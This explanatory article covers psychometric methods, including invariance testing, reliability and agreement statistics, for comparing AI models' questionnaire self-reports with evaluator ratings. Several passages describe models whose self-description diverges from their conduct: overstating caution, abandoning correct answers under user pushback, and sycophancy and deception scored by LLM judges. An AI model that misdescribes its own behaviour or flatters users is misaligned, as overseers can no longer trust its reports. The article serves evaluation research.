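# Whether an AI system's self-report and evaluators' ratings measure the same construct

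## What self-reports and evaluator ratings are

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers and researchers often want to know how a particular model tends to behave, such as how readily it refuses requests, how much it flatters users, and how careful it is with risky tasks. They can give the model a questionnaire about itself, and its answers are a self-report. They can also have people or other models look at what the model did and fill in a questionnaire about it. Those answers are evaluator ratings.

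An AI system's self-report and an evaluator's rating can both be numbers on the same 1 to 5 scale, but sharing a scale does not guarantee that they measure the same quantity. Psychologists face this problem when friends, relatives and colleagues fill in personality questionnaires about someone who has also filled one in. Most of the tools for studying it come from that research.

### A four-item caution scale

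Suppose a developer wants to measure how cautious a model is. The developer has to infer caution from behavior they can observe, such as refusals and warnings. Psychologists call a quantity that can't be observed directly a construct. A model's actual level of a construct is its latent level, written θ.

A questionnaire approaches θ through items, which are single statements or questions, each with its own score. An invented scale with four items will serve as the running example:

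| Item | Self-report wording | Evaluator wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | I tend to decline ambiguous requests. | It tends to decline ambiguous requests. |
| B | I tend to warn of risks. | It tends to warn of risks. |
| C | I tend to ask before acting. | It tends to ask before acting. |
| D | I tend to stay within my instructions. | It tends to stay within its instructions. |

Every item takes an answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The total is either the sum or the mean of the item scores, and both carry the same information. A model that answers 4, 5, 2 and 4 has a sum of 15 out of a possible 20, or a mean of 3.75.

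On this scale, agreement always means more caution. Many scales also contain reverse-keyed items, where agreement means less of the construct. "I tend to act first and ask later" would be a reverse-keyed partner for item C. The scorer subtracts the answer to such an item from 6 before adding it to the total, so a 5 becomes a 1. Including both kinds of item gives some protection against response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content.

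*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the analysis failed to flip some items that turned out to run against the rest of their scale. On the scale closest to caution, the faulty score correlated −0.42 with the correct one, so models that should have scored high tended to score low.

### How a model answers a questionnaire

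A person usually gets the whole questionnaire at once, while a language model often gets one item at a time, inside a prompt (the text it receives before it writes anything). *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) gave language models a 300-item human personality inventory and built each prompt from a preamble, the item and a postamble. The preamble contained a description of a persona and instructions for what to do with the item.

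Contreras wrote a new questionnaire, with simpler prompts, about things chatbots do, such as hedging, refusing and adding unrequested detail. A standing instruction tells the model that it will read a statement, that there are no right or wrong answers, and that it must reply with a whole number from 1 to 5 in a fixed format. The next message gives the statement, asks how well it describes the model's typical behaviour and lists the five labels. A script then extracts the number from the model's reply. Each item is given in a new conversation, so the model cannot see its earlier answers.

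Models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The same item may therefore draw a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. Contreras ran each item 30 times per model and took the mean as that model's item score. Some providers also disclose the probability $p_k$ that the model assigns to each answer $k$, in which case one can compute the expected score without repeated runs:

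$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \cdot p_k$$

A model that puts 10% probability on answer 3, 60% on answer 4 and 30% on answer 5 has an expected score of 4.2. The average answer over 30 runs estimates the same number.

Running one model thirty times is more like asking one person the same thing thirty times than asking thirty people. Statistics about a questionnaire need many respondents, and researchers have supplied them in different ways. Contreras treated each of 25 models as one respondent. The 2023 personality study turned a single model into many simulated profiles by varying the biographical description and the instructions around each item. In *Beyond Self-Reports*, Huang and Hadfi (2025) had GPT-4o play 100 characters, each with a name, an age, a gender and a prescribed personality. A correlation across models concerns differences between models, while a correlation across characters concerns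 differences between the roles one model plays, so evidence of one sort does not settle a question about the other.

### How an evaluator rates the same model

Evaluators rate transcripts, the records of what a model received and what it wrote or did in return. To collect them, Contreras wrote 20 user messages that invite a behaviour without requiring it. One asks for restaurant recommendations in a way that leaves room for strong opinions. Each of the 25 models answered each message five times, which gave 2,500 responses.

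Contreras then recruited 151 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to rate 300 of those responses. Each rater read the full exchange and scored five statements from 1 to 5, one for each construct. The statement closest to caution was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked". Raters saw either this wording or a reversed one, at random.

A large language model (LLM) can do the same job, in which case it is called an LLM judge. Contreras had three LLM judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) score all the responses on the same statements, except that no judge scored a model from its own developer. A model's score is the average of its ratings across evaluators and transcripts. In this study, a typical model's human score is based on 37 ratings.

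LLM judges are now routine in safety testing. Petri, an open-source toolbox that Anthropic launched in October 2025, uses one model as an "auditor" to play out scenarios with the system under test and a second model as a judge to score the transcripts. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge scores several dimensions, including sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and deception. These scores are evaluator ratings, and they have no self-report counterpart unless someone writes a matching item for the model to answer about itself.

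### Parallel forms

The two columns of wording in the caution scale are parallel forms, meaning that the items match one to one and only the subject of the sentence changes. Huang and Hadfi provide a real example with 50 statements from a public personality questionnaire. A character played by GPT-4o rates how accurately each statement describes "you". An observer then uses the same five labels to rate how accurately the statement describes the character, who is referred to by name. GPT-4o also plays the observer, a friend, relative or colleague who has had five conversations with the character. Each character has 15 observers, and the mean of their scores is the observer rating.

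The wording matches almost perfectly in this design. The evidence behind the answers does not. The prompt for the self-report contains a description of the character's personality and none of the conversations, while the prompt for the observer contains the conversations and no such description. Something similar holds for the caution scale. A model answers item A from whatever its training has led it to write about itself. An evaluator answers from the transcripts, and if no transcript happens to contain an ambiguous request, the evaluator can only guess. So matched wording removes one explanation for a difference between the scores and leaves the rest standing. (Test theory also has a stricter use of "parallel", for two forms that give every respondent the same true score with the same amount of error. Changing "I" to "it" does not guarantee that.)

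Matched wording works best when an outsider could in principle answer the item. Contreras followed this rule in writing the self-report items, which describe observable tendencies ("I tend to") rather than inner states ("I feel"). However, the two questionnaires in that study are not parallel forms. The self-report scale for guardedness, the construct nearest to caution, has 16 items, while the evaluators rated a single statement with different wording. Researchers can still correlate the two scores across models, but they can't test whether an item works the same way for both sources, because the evaluators never scored the self-report items.

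### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

All of these scores contain some noise, which can come from random variation between runs, disagreement among raters, or the particular choice of items. Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that is not random error. If caution totals vary across models with a variance of 1.0, and 0.2 of that is noise, the reliability is 0.8. An error that is the same for every model does not lower reliability. If every model's self-reported caution score were one point too high, the differences between models would stay the same.

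Cronbach's alpha is a common estimate of a scale's reliability, computed from the number of items and how strongly their scores rise and fall together across respondents. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Rejoinder*, describe it as a lower bound on the reliability of the total score and add that it does not show which factors the items contain.

People often miss that last point. *Cronbach’s alpha in mathematics education research* cites a study that took alphas between 0.90 and 0.92 as a sign that its survey measured one construct, and classes this as a misuse. The formula makes the trouble easy to see. When all items have the same spread,

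$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

where $k$ is the number of items and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between pairs of them. What the items are about does not enter the calculation. Nor does a large alpha require that they all be about one thing. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical rating scales, repeats an older calculation for a scale that mixes three unrelated dimensions, with items that correlate at only 0.30 inside each dimension. Six items give an alpha of 0.28 and eighteen give 0.64. By the same formula, sixty would give 0.87, which most researchers would accept without comment, and the scale would still be measuring three unrelated things.

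A scale that measures only one thing may still measure the wrong thing. The four caution items would correlate equally well whether they all reflected how cautiously a model acts or how cautious it has learned to sound when asked about itself. *ActTraitBench* (2026) warns that alpha can also mislead because language models often agree even with conflicting statements. Determining whether a scale measures behavior, learned self-description, or a tendency to agree requires information from outside the questionnaire.

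### Why people compare the two

Evaluator ratings are one source of such information, and researchers probably collect both scores most often to validate a questionnaire. If models that rate themselves as cautious also seem cautious to people who read their transcripts, that is some evidence that the questionnaire is valid. Contreras uses human ratings as the standard for checking the self-report.

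Another reason is that self-reports take less work to collect than ratings. A model answers each item with one digit, whereas a rating requires a scenario, a transcript and someone's time. In Contreras's study, the human raters covered only 300 of 2,500 responses. Longer tasks require more work. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, note that long interactions, and those where a model uses tools or deals with several parties, take many resources to construct and are hard to measure faithfully. Developers may then be inclined to rely on the model's self-report. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, likewise treat questionnaires as low-effort probes that might replace resource-intensive sets of behavioural tests, provided the answers predict the behaviour.

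Other researchers study the disagreement itself. A model that describes itself as careful but acts carelessly is a safety problem, and the size of the difference might serve as a warning. Blandfort and Pawar ask a model how often it will do something, such as abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back, and subtract the actual rate from its answer. A negative average means that the behaviour happens more often than the model predicted.

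These purposes require different degrees of comparability between the scores. For validation, it may be enough that both sources rank the models in roughly the same order, even if one source scores every model a point higher. A developer who wants to replace ratings with self-reports and apply the same cut-off to both needs the numbers to be interchangeable. Measuring a gap between words and conduct is at least as demanding. If a model gives itself a caution total of 17 and evaluators give it 12, the model might be overstating its caution. But the evaluators might also hold "tends to warn of risks" to a stricter standard than the model does, or the transcripts might have offered few risks to warn about. Reading the difference as a gap between words and conduct assumes that a 4 on an item represents the same amount of caution whichever source gave it.

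## What it means for two measures to share a construct

Psychologists make that assumption precise with a measurement model, an equation that connects an item score to the latent level behind it. For item $i$, source $s$ and system $j$,

$$x_{ijs} = \tau_{is} + \lambda_{is}\,\theta_{js} + \varepsilon_{ijs}$$

Here $x$ is the item score, $\theta$ is the system's latent level, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. The intercept $\tau$ is the expected score of a system whose latent level is 0. The loading $\lambda$ is how many points the expected score rises when the latent level rises by one unit. The latent level also has the subscript $s$ because the quantity behind a model's self-report might differ from the quantity behind evaluators' ratings of it.

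Take item B, "I tend to warn of risks", and let 0 stand for the average model. If the self-report has an intercept of 3.5 and a loading of 0.5, a model one unit above average should score 4.0. Evaluators with a stricter idea of what counts as a warning might have an intercept of 2.9 and the same loading, so they would give that model 3.4. Evaluators whose transcripts contain few risks have a different problem. Their scores hardly depend on the model's caution, and their loading might be only 0.1. Two models that lie one unit above and one unit below average would then differ by 1.0 point on the self-report and by 0.2 points in the ratings. (The straight line is an approximation, since real answers stop at 1 and 5.)

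### Matching parameters and matching levels

"The self-report and the ratings measure the same construct" contains two claims, neither of which implies the other. One is that the parameters match, so that each item has the same τ and λ in both sources. The other is that the levels match, so that θ from the self-report and θ from the ratings correlate close to 1 across systems.

Both claims hold for two Celsius thermometers on the same wall. For the caution scale, they would mean that a model and its evaluators use the items in the same way, and that the models with the highest latent levels in self-reports also have the highest latent levels in evaluators' ratings.

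If someone moves one of two thermometers to the garden, their parameters still match, but their readings no longer rise and fall together. Both thermometers work, but they now measure the temperature of different places. For AI systems, matching parameters with diverging readings is probably the most worrying combination. A self-report might measure how cautious a model has learned to sound, while the ratings measure how cautiously it acts, even though all four items have the same loadings in both.

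A Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer on the same wall measure the same temperature on different scales. The Fahrenheit reading is 32 plus 1.8 times the Celsius reading, so the two correlate perfectly, but subtracting 20°C from 68°F gives a meaningless number. Kelvin and Celsius differ only in the intercept, as do self-reports and evaluators' ratings when evaluators score every model one point lower than it scores itself.

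With the Fahrenheit thermometer in the garden and the Celsius one indoors, both claims fail. Both can also fail for real questionnaires. Geiser, Burns and Servera (2014), in *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods*, analysed ratings of about 700 Spanish schoolchildren by their mothers, fathers and teachers, all using the same questionnaire on attention deficit and hyperactivity disorder. On inattention, the teachers' intercepts were lower than the parents', and the latent levels of parents and teachers correlated at only about 0.45. On hyperactivity, loadings and intercepts were equal for all three kinds of rater, but the latent correlation was 0.81 between mothers and fathers and only 0.42 between either parent and the teacher. This resembles having two thermometers on the same scale, one indoors and one in the garden, with home and school as the two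 places.

### Levels of invariance

Researchers test whether the parameters match in steps, and each step adds a constraint to the one before.

| Level | Equal across sources | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Number of factors and which items belong to each | Correlations between standardised latent levels |
| Metric (or weak) | Also the loadings | Differences between systems, in the same units |
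| Scalar (or strong) | Also the intercepts | Mean latent levels of the two sources |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Item scores with the same precision, and so a common cut-off |

If errors are normally distributed, strict invariance is equivalent to full measurement invariance, which means that an item's scores at a given latent level follow the same distribution whichever source gives them.

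To test a level, a researcher fits the model with and without the new constraint and checks whether the fit gets clearly worse. In the hyperactivity data, equal loadings added 3.7 to the chi-square measure of misfit, and equal intercepts added another 8.45. Each step removed four free parameters, and neither increase was statistically significant. Equal error variances removed six more parameters and added 22.75, which was significant. So hyperactivity reached scalar invariance but not strict invariance, and Geiser and colleagues could compare the means. Teachers rated hyperactivity about a third of a standard deviation lower than parents did. For inattention, equal intercepts added 165 to the misfit, so the teachers' and parents' means were not comparable. Geiser and colleagues suggest that teachers see a wide range of distraction in class and therefore require more serious symptoms before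 they give the same score.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much invariance a correlation needs. Geiser and colleagues hold that configural invariance is enough for standardised coefficients, citing earlier work that related ability tests to ratings on entirely different scales. Personality researchers usually require metric invariance before comparing people's relative standing. The stricter rule makes sense for totals, because if evaluators' totals depend mostly on warnings and self-report totals mostly on refusals, the two totals rank models on different mixtures of behaviour.

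Scalar invariance also has a blind spot. The latent level has no natural zero, and for any constant $c$,

$$\tau_i + \lambda_i\theta = (\tau_i - \lambda_i c) + \lambda_i(\theta + c)$$

A test of scalar invariance can find an item that is out of line with the others, but it cannot distinguish a shift in every intercept, in proportion to the loadings, from a change in everyone's latent level. If two equally warm rooms were measured, one with Kelvin thermometers and the other with Celsius ones, the thermometers would pass the test and the Kelvin room would appear 273 degrees hotter. Similarly, if evaluators score all four caution items half a point lower than models do, and the loadings are equal, the items pass and the half point appears as a difference in mean caution, whether the models overstate their caution or the evaluators are strict. Telling these two explanations apart requires a fixed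 point from outside the scale, such as an anchor item that there is independent reason to trust.

### The human benchmark

Personality psychologists often replace a self-report with a rating from a friend or relative (an informant), but for a long time they rarely checked whether the items worked the same way in both. Mottus, Allik and Realo (2019) tested this in a sample of 3,253 in *Do self-reports and informant-ratings measure the same personality constructs?* They used the Five-Factor Model, which describes personality with five broad domains (neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness) and 30 narrower facets.

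All 30 facets and every domain except Agreeableness reached metric invariance, but ten facets and Agreeableness failed scalar invariance. Mottus and colleagues conclude that the two sources measure similar constructs for most research purposes, because most researchers compare people's relative standing. The scalar failures are a greater concern for anyone who wants to compare means.

The result also depends on how the data are analyzed. The preprint abstract of *Do self-reports and informant-ratings measure the same personality constructs?* gives the same sample size as the published version and reports that 26 facets and four domains reached metric invariance. But 28 of the 35 scales failed scalar invariance in the preprint and 11 failed in the published version, presumably because the criteria for passing changed. Olino and Klein (2015), in *Psychometric comparison of self and informant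 reports of personality*, tested only four scales, including one for harm avoidance, and found configural, metric and scalar invariance for all of them.

Scalar invariance matters when asking whether people describe themselves too favourably, a question similar to the one about AI systems. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 152 samples, found almost no average difference between self-report and informant means (−0.038 standard deviations). This is evidence against general self-flattery only if people rating themselves and their informants use the items in the same way.

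Even in people, where metric invariance mostly holds, self-reports and informant ratings agree only partly on a person's level of a trait. Mottus, McCrae and colleagues (2014) correlated the two on the variance common to each domain and got values from 0.36 to 0.65, with a mean of 0.49. *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, with 921 people and 1,554 informants, reports higher agreement for four domains, from 0.63 to 0.72, and 0.42 for Openness. None of these correlations is close to 1, so the two measures capture different quantities that overlap.

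### Trait, reputation and identity

McAbee and Connelly proposed a way to describe that overlap in 2016. Their trait-reputation-identity model splits the judgments into a part that self and informants share (the trait), a part unique to the self-report (identity) and a part that informants share with one another but not with the self (reputation). In a simplified form, with all parts uncorrelated and on the same scale,

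$$\theta_{\text{self}} = aT + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,I \qquad \theta_{\text{informant}} = bT + \sqrt{1-b^2}\,R$$

and the correlation between the two latent levels is $ab$. If the trait makes up half of the variance on each side, the correlation is 0.5, roughly the mean that Mottus, McCrae and colleagues found. Several informants are necessary here, since with only one, nobody can tell a reputation from that informant's private opinion.

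A language model's identity could be a habit of describing itself as careful, which the model learned from text about AI systems. Its reputation could be an impression that evaluators share for reasons unrelated to how careful it is. For example, several LLM judges might all rate the model as careful because its tone is polite.

The content of an item affects which part it reflects. In *What defines Traits, Reputations, and Identity?*, Wiedenroth, Connelly and colleagues (2025) fitted models of this kind to two samples, one of 664 people with 1,615 informants and one of 478 people with 1,434 informants. Items about observable behaviour and emotion reflected the trait more strongly, while items about thoughts and other hidden content reflected identity more strongly. The EJP Blog's *Interview with Anne Wiedenroth* gives "yells at people" as an example of an observable item and "believes that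 they are better than others" as an example of a cognitive one. The four caution items are all about observable behaviour, which should favour agreement if the result carries over from people to models.

Information that only one source provides may still be meaningful. *What is the moral person like?* (2024) applied the same split to moral character. People with a higher shared score donated more money in a laboratory game, while people with a higher moral identity, the part unique to self-report, endorsed various moral principles more strongly. The part of a model's self-description that evaluators don't share might likewise predict, for example, what the model will say about AI safety when a user asks, without predicting how it acts.

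### Adding a second construct

A correlation between self-reported and rated caution is hard to interpret in isolation. Perhaps models that describe themselves favourably on everything also impress evaluators on everything. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, dealt with this by measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. Here is an invented matrix for caution and honesty, with reliabilities in parentheses:

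| | Caution, self | Honesty, self | Caution, rated | Honesty, rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, self | (0.88) | | | |
| Honesty, self | 0.65 | (0.85) | | |
| Caution, rated | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.80) | |
| Honesty, rated | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.45 | (0.78) |

The correlations between sources for the same trait are 0.30 and 0.27. Campbell and Fiske require them to be reliably above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. They should also exceed 0.20 and 0.22, the correlations between different traits in different sources, and here they do so by a small margin. A harder requirement is that they exceed 0.65 and 0.45, the correlations between different traits within one source. They fall well short. If one wants to guess how cautious a model will call itself, it helps more to know how honest it calls itself than to know how cautious evaluators find it. (Campbell and Fiske also look for the same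 pattern of correlations among the traits in every part of the matrix, which takes at least three traits.)

In real matrices, two sources' ratings of the same variable often correlate less strongly than some ratings of different variables. Campbell and Fiske discuss a study in which military officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership on 11 variables. Only one variable had a correlation between self-ratings and subordinates' ratings (0.29) that exceeded all the correlations between different variables across the two sources. No variable had one that exceeded the correlations between different variables within a source. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent extension of Campbell and Fiske's method, applies the same logic to latent correlations so that unreliable scores do not distort the comparison.

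The matrix is informative only if the methods are at least partly independent. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum between them. The design in which GPT-4o played both the character and the observers falls some way towards the reliability end, because both sets of answers drew on the same model's associations between words and traits.

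### Right predictions for the wrong reason

Suppose a developer trains all its newer models on more text that describes AI systems as careful, and also gives them more training in refusing risky requests. The text raises the models' self-reported caution and the refusal training raises evaluators' ratings of it, so the two scores correlate strongly across models, even though no model's conduct influences its answers. Is the self-report a valid measure of caution?

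Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test scores. On this causal account, the self-report is not valid, however well it predicts ratings. The obvious experiment is to train one model to act less cautiously, with no text about itself in the training data, and see whether its self-reported caution falls.

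In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) tie validity to a network of lawful relations among constructs and observations. A test gains support as predictions from the network come true, and Campbell and Fiske quote their view that success with very different criteria counts for more than success with similar ones. On this account, the correlation with ratings supports the self-report. But a reasonable network for caution would also predict that a model retrained to take more risks rates itself as less cautious. If someone runs that experiment and the model's answers don't change, the self-report loses support on this account too.

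So the two accounts differ mainly when nobody has run the experiment. A correlation across models, like the one Contreras computed for 25 of them, partly supports a shared construct on the network account but leaves the causal question open. This matters in practice because a developer can use the self-report to predict ratings only as long as descriptive text and refusal training increase together. When a new model gets one without the other, the prediction fails, and the developer can't tell from the questionnaire that it has.

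The network account offers little guidance on what to test. Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* presents Campbell and Fiske's matrix as a practical method for researchers who found the network useful in theory but had no procedure for applying it. The causal account requires a common cause that may not exist. If a model's refusals, warnings and questions are separate habits learned from separate training data, no single level of caution causes them. One factor could still fit the scores well, because the θ in the measurement model is only whatever makes the items vary together.

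### Why human thresholds may not transfer

Many studies of language models skip the full series of invariance tests and compare factor structures with Tucker's congruence coefficient. For two lists of loadings $a$ and $b$,

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Psychologists commonly read φ values from about 0.85 as fair similarity and those above 0.95 as near equality. But φ is high whenever all the loadings are positive and of similar size. Suppose items A to D have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in the self-report and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in the ratings. The order is exactly reversed, and φ is still 0.94.

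Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, measured how much this matters. They gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, had the models answer workplace questionnaires in character, and compared the resulting factor loadings with those of 263 real employees. To see how high φ gets by chance, they shuffled the item labels 500 times, recomputing it each time.

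On a scale of attitudes to change, only 16 models beat chance. On a questionnaire about work performance, the mean φ was 0.83, the chance average was only 0.37, and all 30 models with a usable factor solution beat chance. On a questionnaire about work engagement, the mean φ was slightly higher, at 0.86, but the chance average was 0.76. Ten of the 37 models fell within the chance range, including one whose φ of 0.856 would pass the usual threshold. A fixed threshold would therefore have made the evidence for engagement look stronger than the evidence for performance, when it was weaker.

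The simulated answers were also more uniform than the employees'. On average, 67% of the pairs of subscales within a questionnaire were too closely related to count as distinct, compared with 33% for the employees. This probably contributes to the high chance values, because shuffling nearly equal loadings changes little. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also attempted a standard invariance test, based on how far a fit index drops as constraints are added, but left it out of their scoring because the factor models did not converge reliably.

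In the earlier paper *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues gave models a 50-item questionnaire on the five personality domains. The five factors found in human answers did not appear in the models' answers, and models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Without a common factor structure, even configural invariance between people and models did not hold.

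Both of these studies compare models with people, so a scale's passing or failing that comparison doesn't establish whether it works the same way for a model's self-report and its evaluators' ratings.

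## What agreement statistics show

Researchers who have only total scores can't test invariance, but they can still report an agreement statistic. Several are in common use, and they can support opposite conclusions about the same data.

Suppose five models give themselves caution totals of 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 out of 20. A strict panel of evaluators gives them, in the same order, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. A scattered panel gives them 15, 12, 14, 16 and 13. The strict panel ranks the models exactly as the self-reports do but scores each one four points lower. The scattered panel has the same mean as the self-reports, 14, but its ranking is uncorrelated with theirs.

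| Statistic | Unaffected by | Strict panel | Scattered panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | A constant gap or a different spread | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Spearman correlation | Any change that keeps the order | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean difference (self minus rating) | Which models score high | 4 | 0 |
| 95% limits of agreement | How much the models differ in caution | 4 to 4 | −4.4 to 4.4 |
| Consistency ICC | A constant gap | 1.00 | 0.00 |
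| Absolute-agreement ICC | Adding the same amount to both sources | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Lin's concordance coefficient | Adding the same amount to both sources | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Weighted kappa (squared weights) | Adding the same amount to both sources | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distances) | Which source gave which score | −0.20 | 0.10 |

### Correlation and limits of agreement

If each model is a point on a graph, with its self-report on one axis and its rating on the other, Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It is 1 when they all fall on a rising line, whatever the line's slope or height. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's computed on ranks, so it measures only how closely the two orders match. If the strict panel had given the last model 20 instead of 12, Spearman's correlation would still be 1, but Pearson's would fall to 0.85.

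The mean difference measures whether one source scores higher overall. It is zero for the scattered panel, even though the two sources differ by three points on two of the five models.

In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) asked when a doctor can replace one instrument with another. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, using a large and a small meter. The readings correlated at 0.94, and the large meter read only 2.1 litres per minute lower on average. But the differences had a standard deviation of 38.8 litres per minute. About 95% of differences should lie within two standard deviations of the mean difference, between what Bland and Altman call the limits of agreement. For these meters the limits were −79.7 and 75.5 litres per minute, too far apart for clinical use.

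The acceptable width for the limits of agreement depends on what the scores are for, and Bland and Altman advise deciding it in advance. For the scattered panel, limits of ±4.4 on a scale from 4 to 20 would make a common cut-off useless. The strict panel's limits have zero width, so a developer could convert its ratings to self-reports by adding 4. No statistic in the table can show what causes this 4-point difference.

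Bland and Altman also recommend plotting each difference against the mean of the two scores. If the differences tend to rise or fall as the mean increases, the two sources have different spreads. That could come from unequal loadings or from more noise in one source.

A correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. In the breathing data, it was 0.94 for everyone together, but 0.88 among people below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those above. The correlation was higher for the whole group because the group varied more, not because the meters worked better. Adding a few old, reckless models to a sample of careful new ones could raise the correlation between self-reported and rated caution in the same way, without any model describing itself more accurately.

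### The two intraclass correlations

An intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between systems. For system $i$ and source $j$, the usual model is

$$x_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + v_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $r_i$ is how far the system lies from it, $c_j$ is a constant bias of the source and $v_{ij}$ is noise. This is the measurement model from the previous section with the loadings forced to be equal. The two forms of the ICC differ in whether the bias counts as error:

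$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_v^2} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_v^2}$$

With $n$ systems and $k$ sources, researchers estimate them from three mean squares:

$$\text{ICC(C,1)} = \frac{MS_r - MS_e}{MS_r + (k-1)MS_e}$$

$$\text{ICC(A,1)} = \frac{MS_r - MS_e}{MS_r + (k-1)MS_e + \frac{k}{n}(MS_c - MS_e)}$$

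$MS_r$ is $k$ times the variance of the systems' average scores, $MS_c$ is $n$ times the variance of the sources' means, and $MS_e$ measures the remaining variation. For the strict panel, the systems' averages are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, with a variance of 2.5, so $MS_r = 5$. The source means are 14 and 10, with a variance of 8, so $MS_c = 40$. No variation remains, so $MS_e = 0$. The consistency ICC is 5/5 = 1, and the agreement ICC is 5/(5 + 16) = 0.24.

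Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both the agreement and consistency forms instead of choosing one beforehand. If the two values are nearly equal, there is little bias. If the consistency value is clearly larger, as it is here, the sources differ by a constant, and the write-up should include both values.

The consistency ICC is still stricter than a correlation. With two sources it equals $2s_{xy}/(s_x^2+s_y^2)$, where $s_{xy}$ is the covariance and $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances. It matches Pearson's correlation only when the variances are equal. For the Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers on one wall, it would be 0.85 because Fahrenheit readings spread out 1.8 times as much.

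The agreement ICC depends on the sample, just as a correlation does. If the five models were twice as far apart in both sources, with self-reports from 10 to 18 and ratings from 6 to 14, the gap between the sources would still be four points, but the agreement ICC would rise from 0.24 to 0.56. An ICC is therefore hard to interpret without the means and spreads of both sources.

The "1" in the labels means that the coefficient describes a single score. Averages of several raters' scores have their own, higher coefficients. Cronbach's alpha is one of these, since it equals the consistency ICC for the raters' average when raters are treated as items. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* therefore warns that alpha does not show whether one rater scores everything higher than another.

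### Lin's coefficient, weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Lin's concordance coefficient measures how close the points lie to the line on which both scores are equal:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2s_{xy}}{s_x^2+s_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2}$$

Lin's concordance correlation coefficient is the two-source consistency ICC with the squared gap between the means added to the denominator. For the strict panel it is 4/(2 + 2 + 16) = 0.20. The agreement ICC is higher, at 0.24, only because it uses variances divided by $n-1$, while Lin's coefficient uses variances divided by $n$. The difference between the two coefficients shrinks as the number of models grows.

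Cohen's kappa is for scores that fall into categories, such as answers from 1 to 5 on one item. It measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_i\,q_j}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of models that score $i$ in the self-report and $j$ in the ratings, $p_i$ is how often the self-report gives score $i$, $q_j$ is how often the ratings give score $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for that pair of scores. With squared penalties, $w_{ij}=(i-j)^2$, weighted kappa always equals Lin's coefficient. With the plain distance $|i-j|$ as the penalty, the strict panel's value drops from 0.20 to exactly 0, so a weighted kappa means little unless its weights are known.

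Krippendorff's alpha has nothing to do with Cronbach's. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

$$\alpha_K = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

It works with any number of raters and with missing scores, which makes it popular for evaluations where no rater sees every response. To find the expected disagreement, one pools all the scores and pairs them up without regard to who gave them. For the strict panel, the average squared disagreement is 16 and the pooled scores give an expected value of 13.3, so alpha is −0.20. People often describe a negative alpha as disagreement worse than chance, and here it occurs alongside a perfect correlation. (The scattered panel's 0.10 comes from having only five models. One never pairs a score with itself, which slightly raises the expected disagreement.)

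### Correcting for unreliability

Noise in either score lowers the correlation between them. As Bland and Altman put it for medical instruments, even a perfect new method will not agree with an old one that gives different readings each time. If researchers know the reliability of both scores, they can estimate what the correlation would be without noise:

$$\hat r = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

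Suppose self-reported and rated caution correlate at 0.40, and the reliabilities are 0.90 for the self-report and 0.40 for the ratings. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities (0.40/0.60) gives an estimated correlation of 0.67 between the two latent levels.

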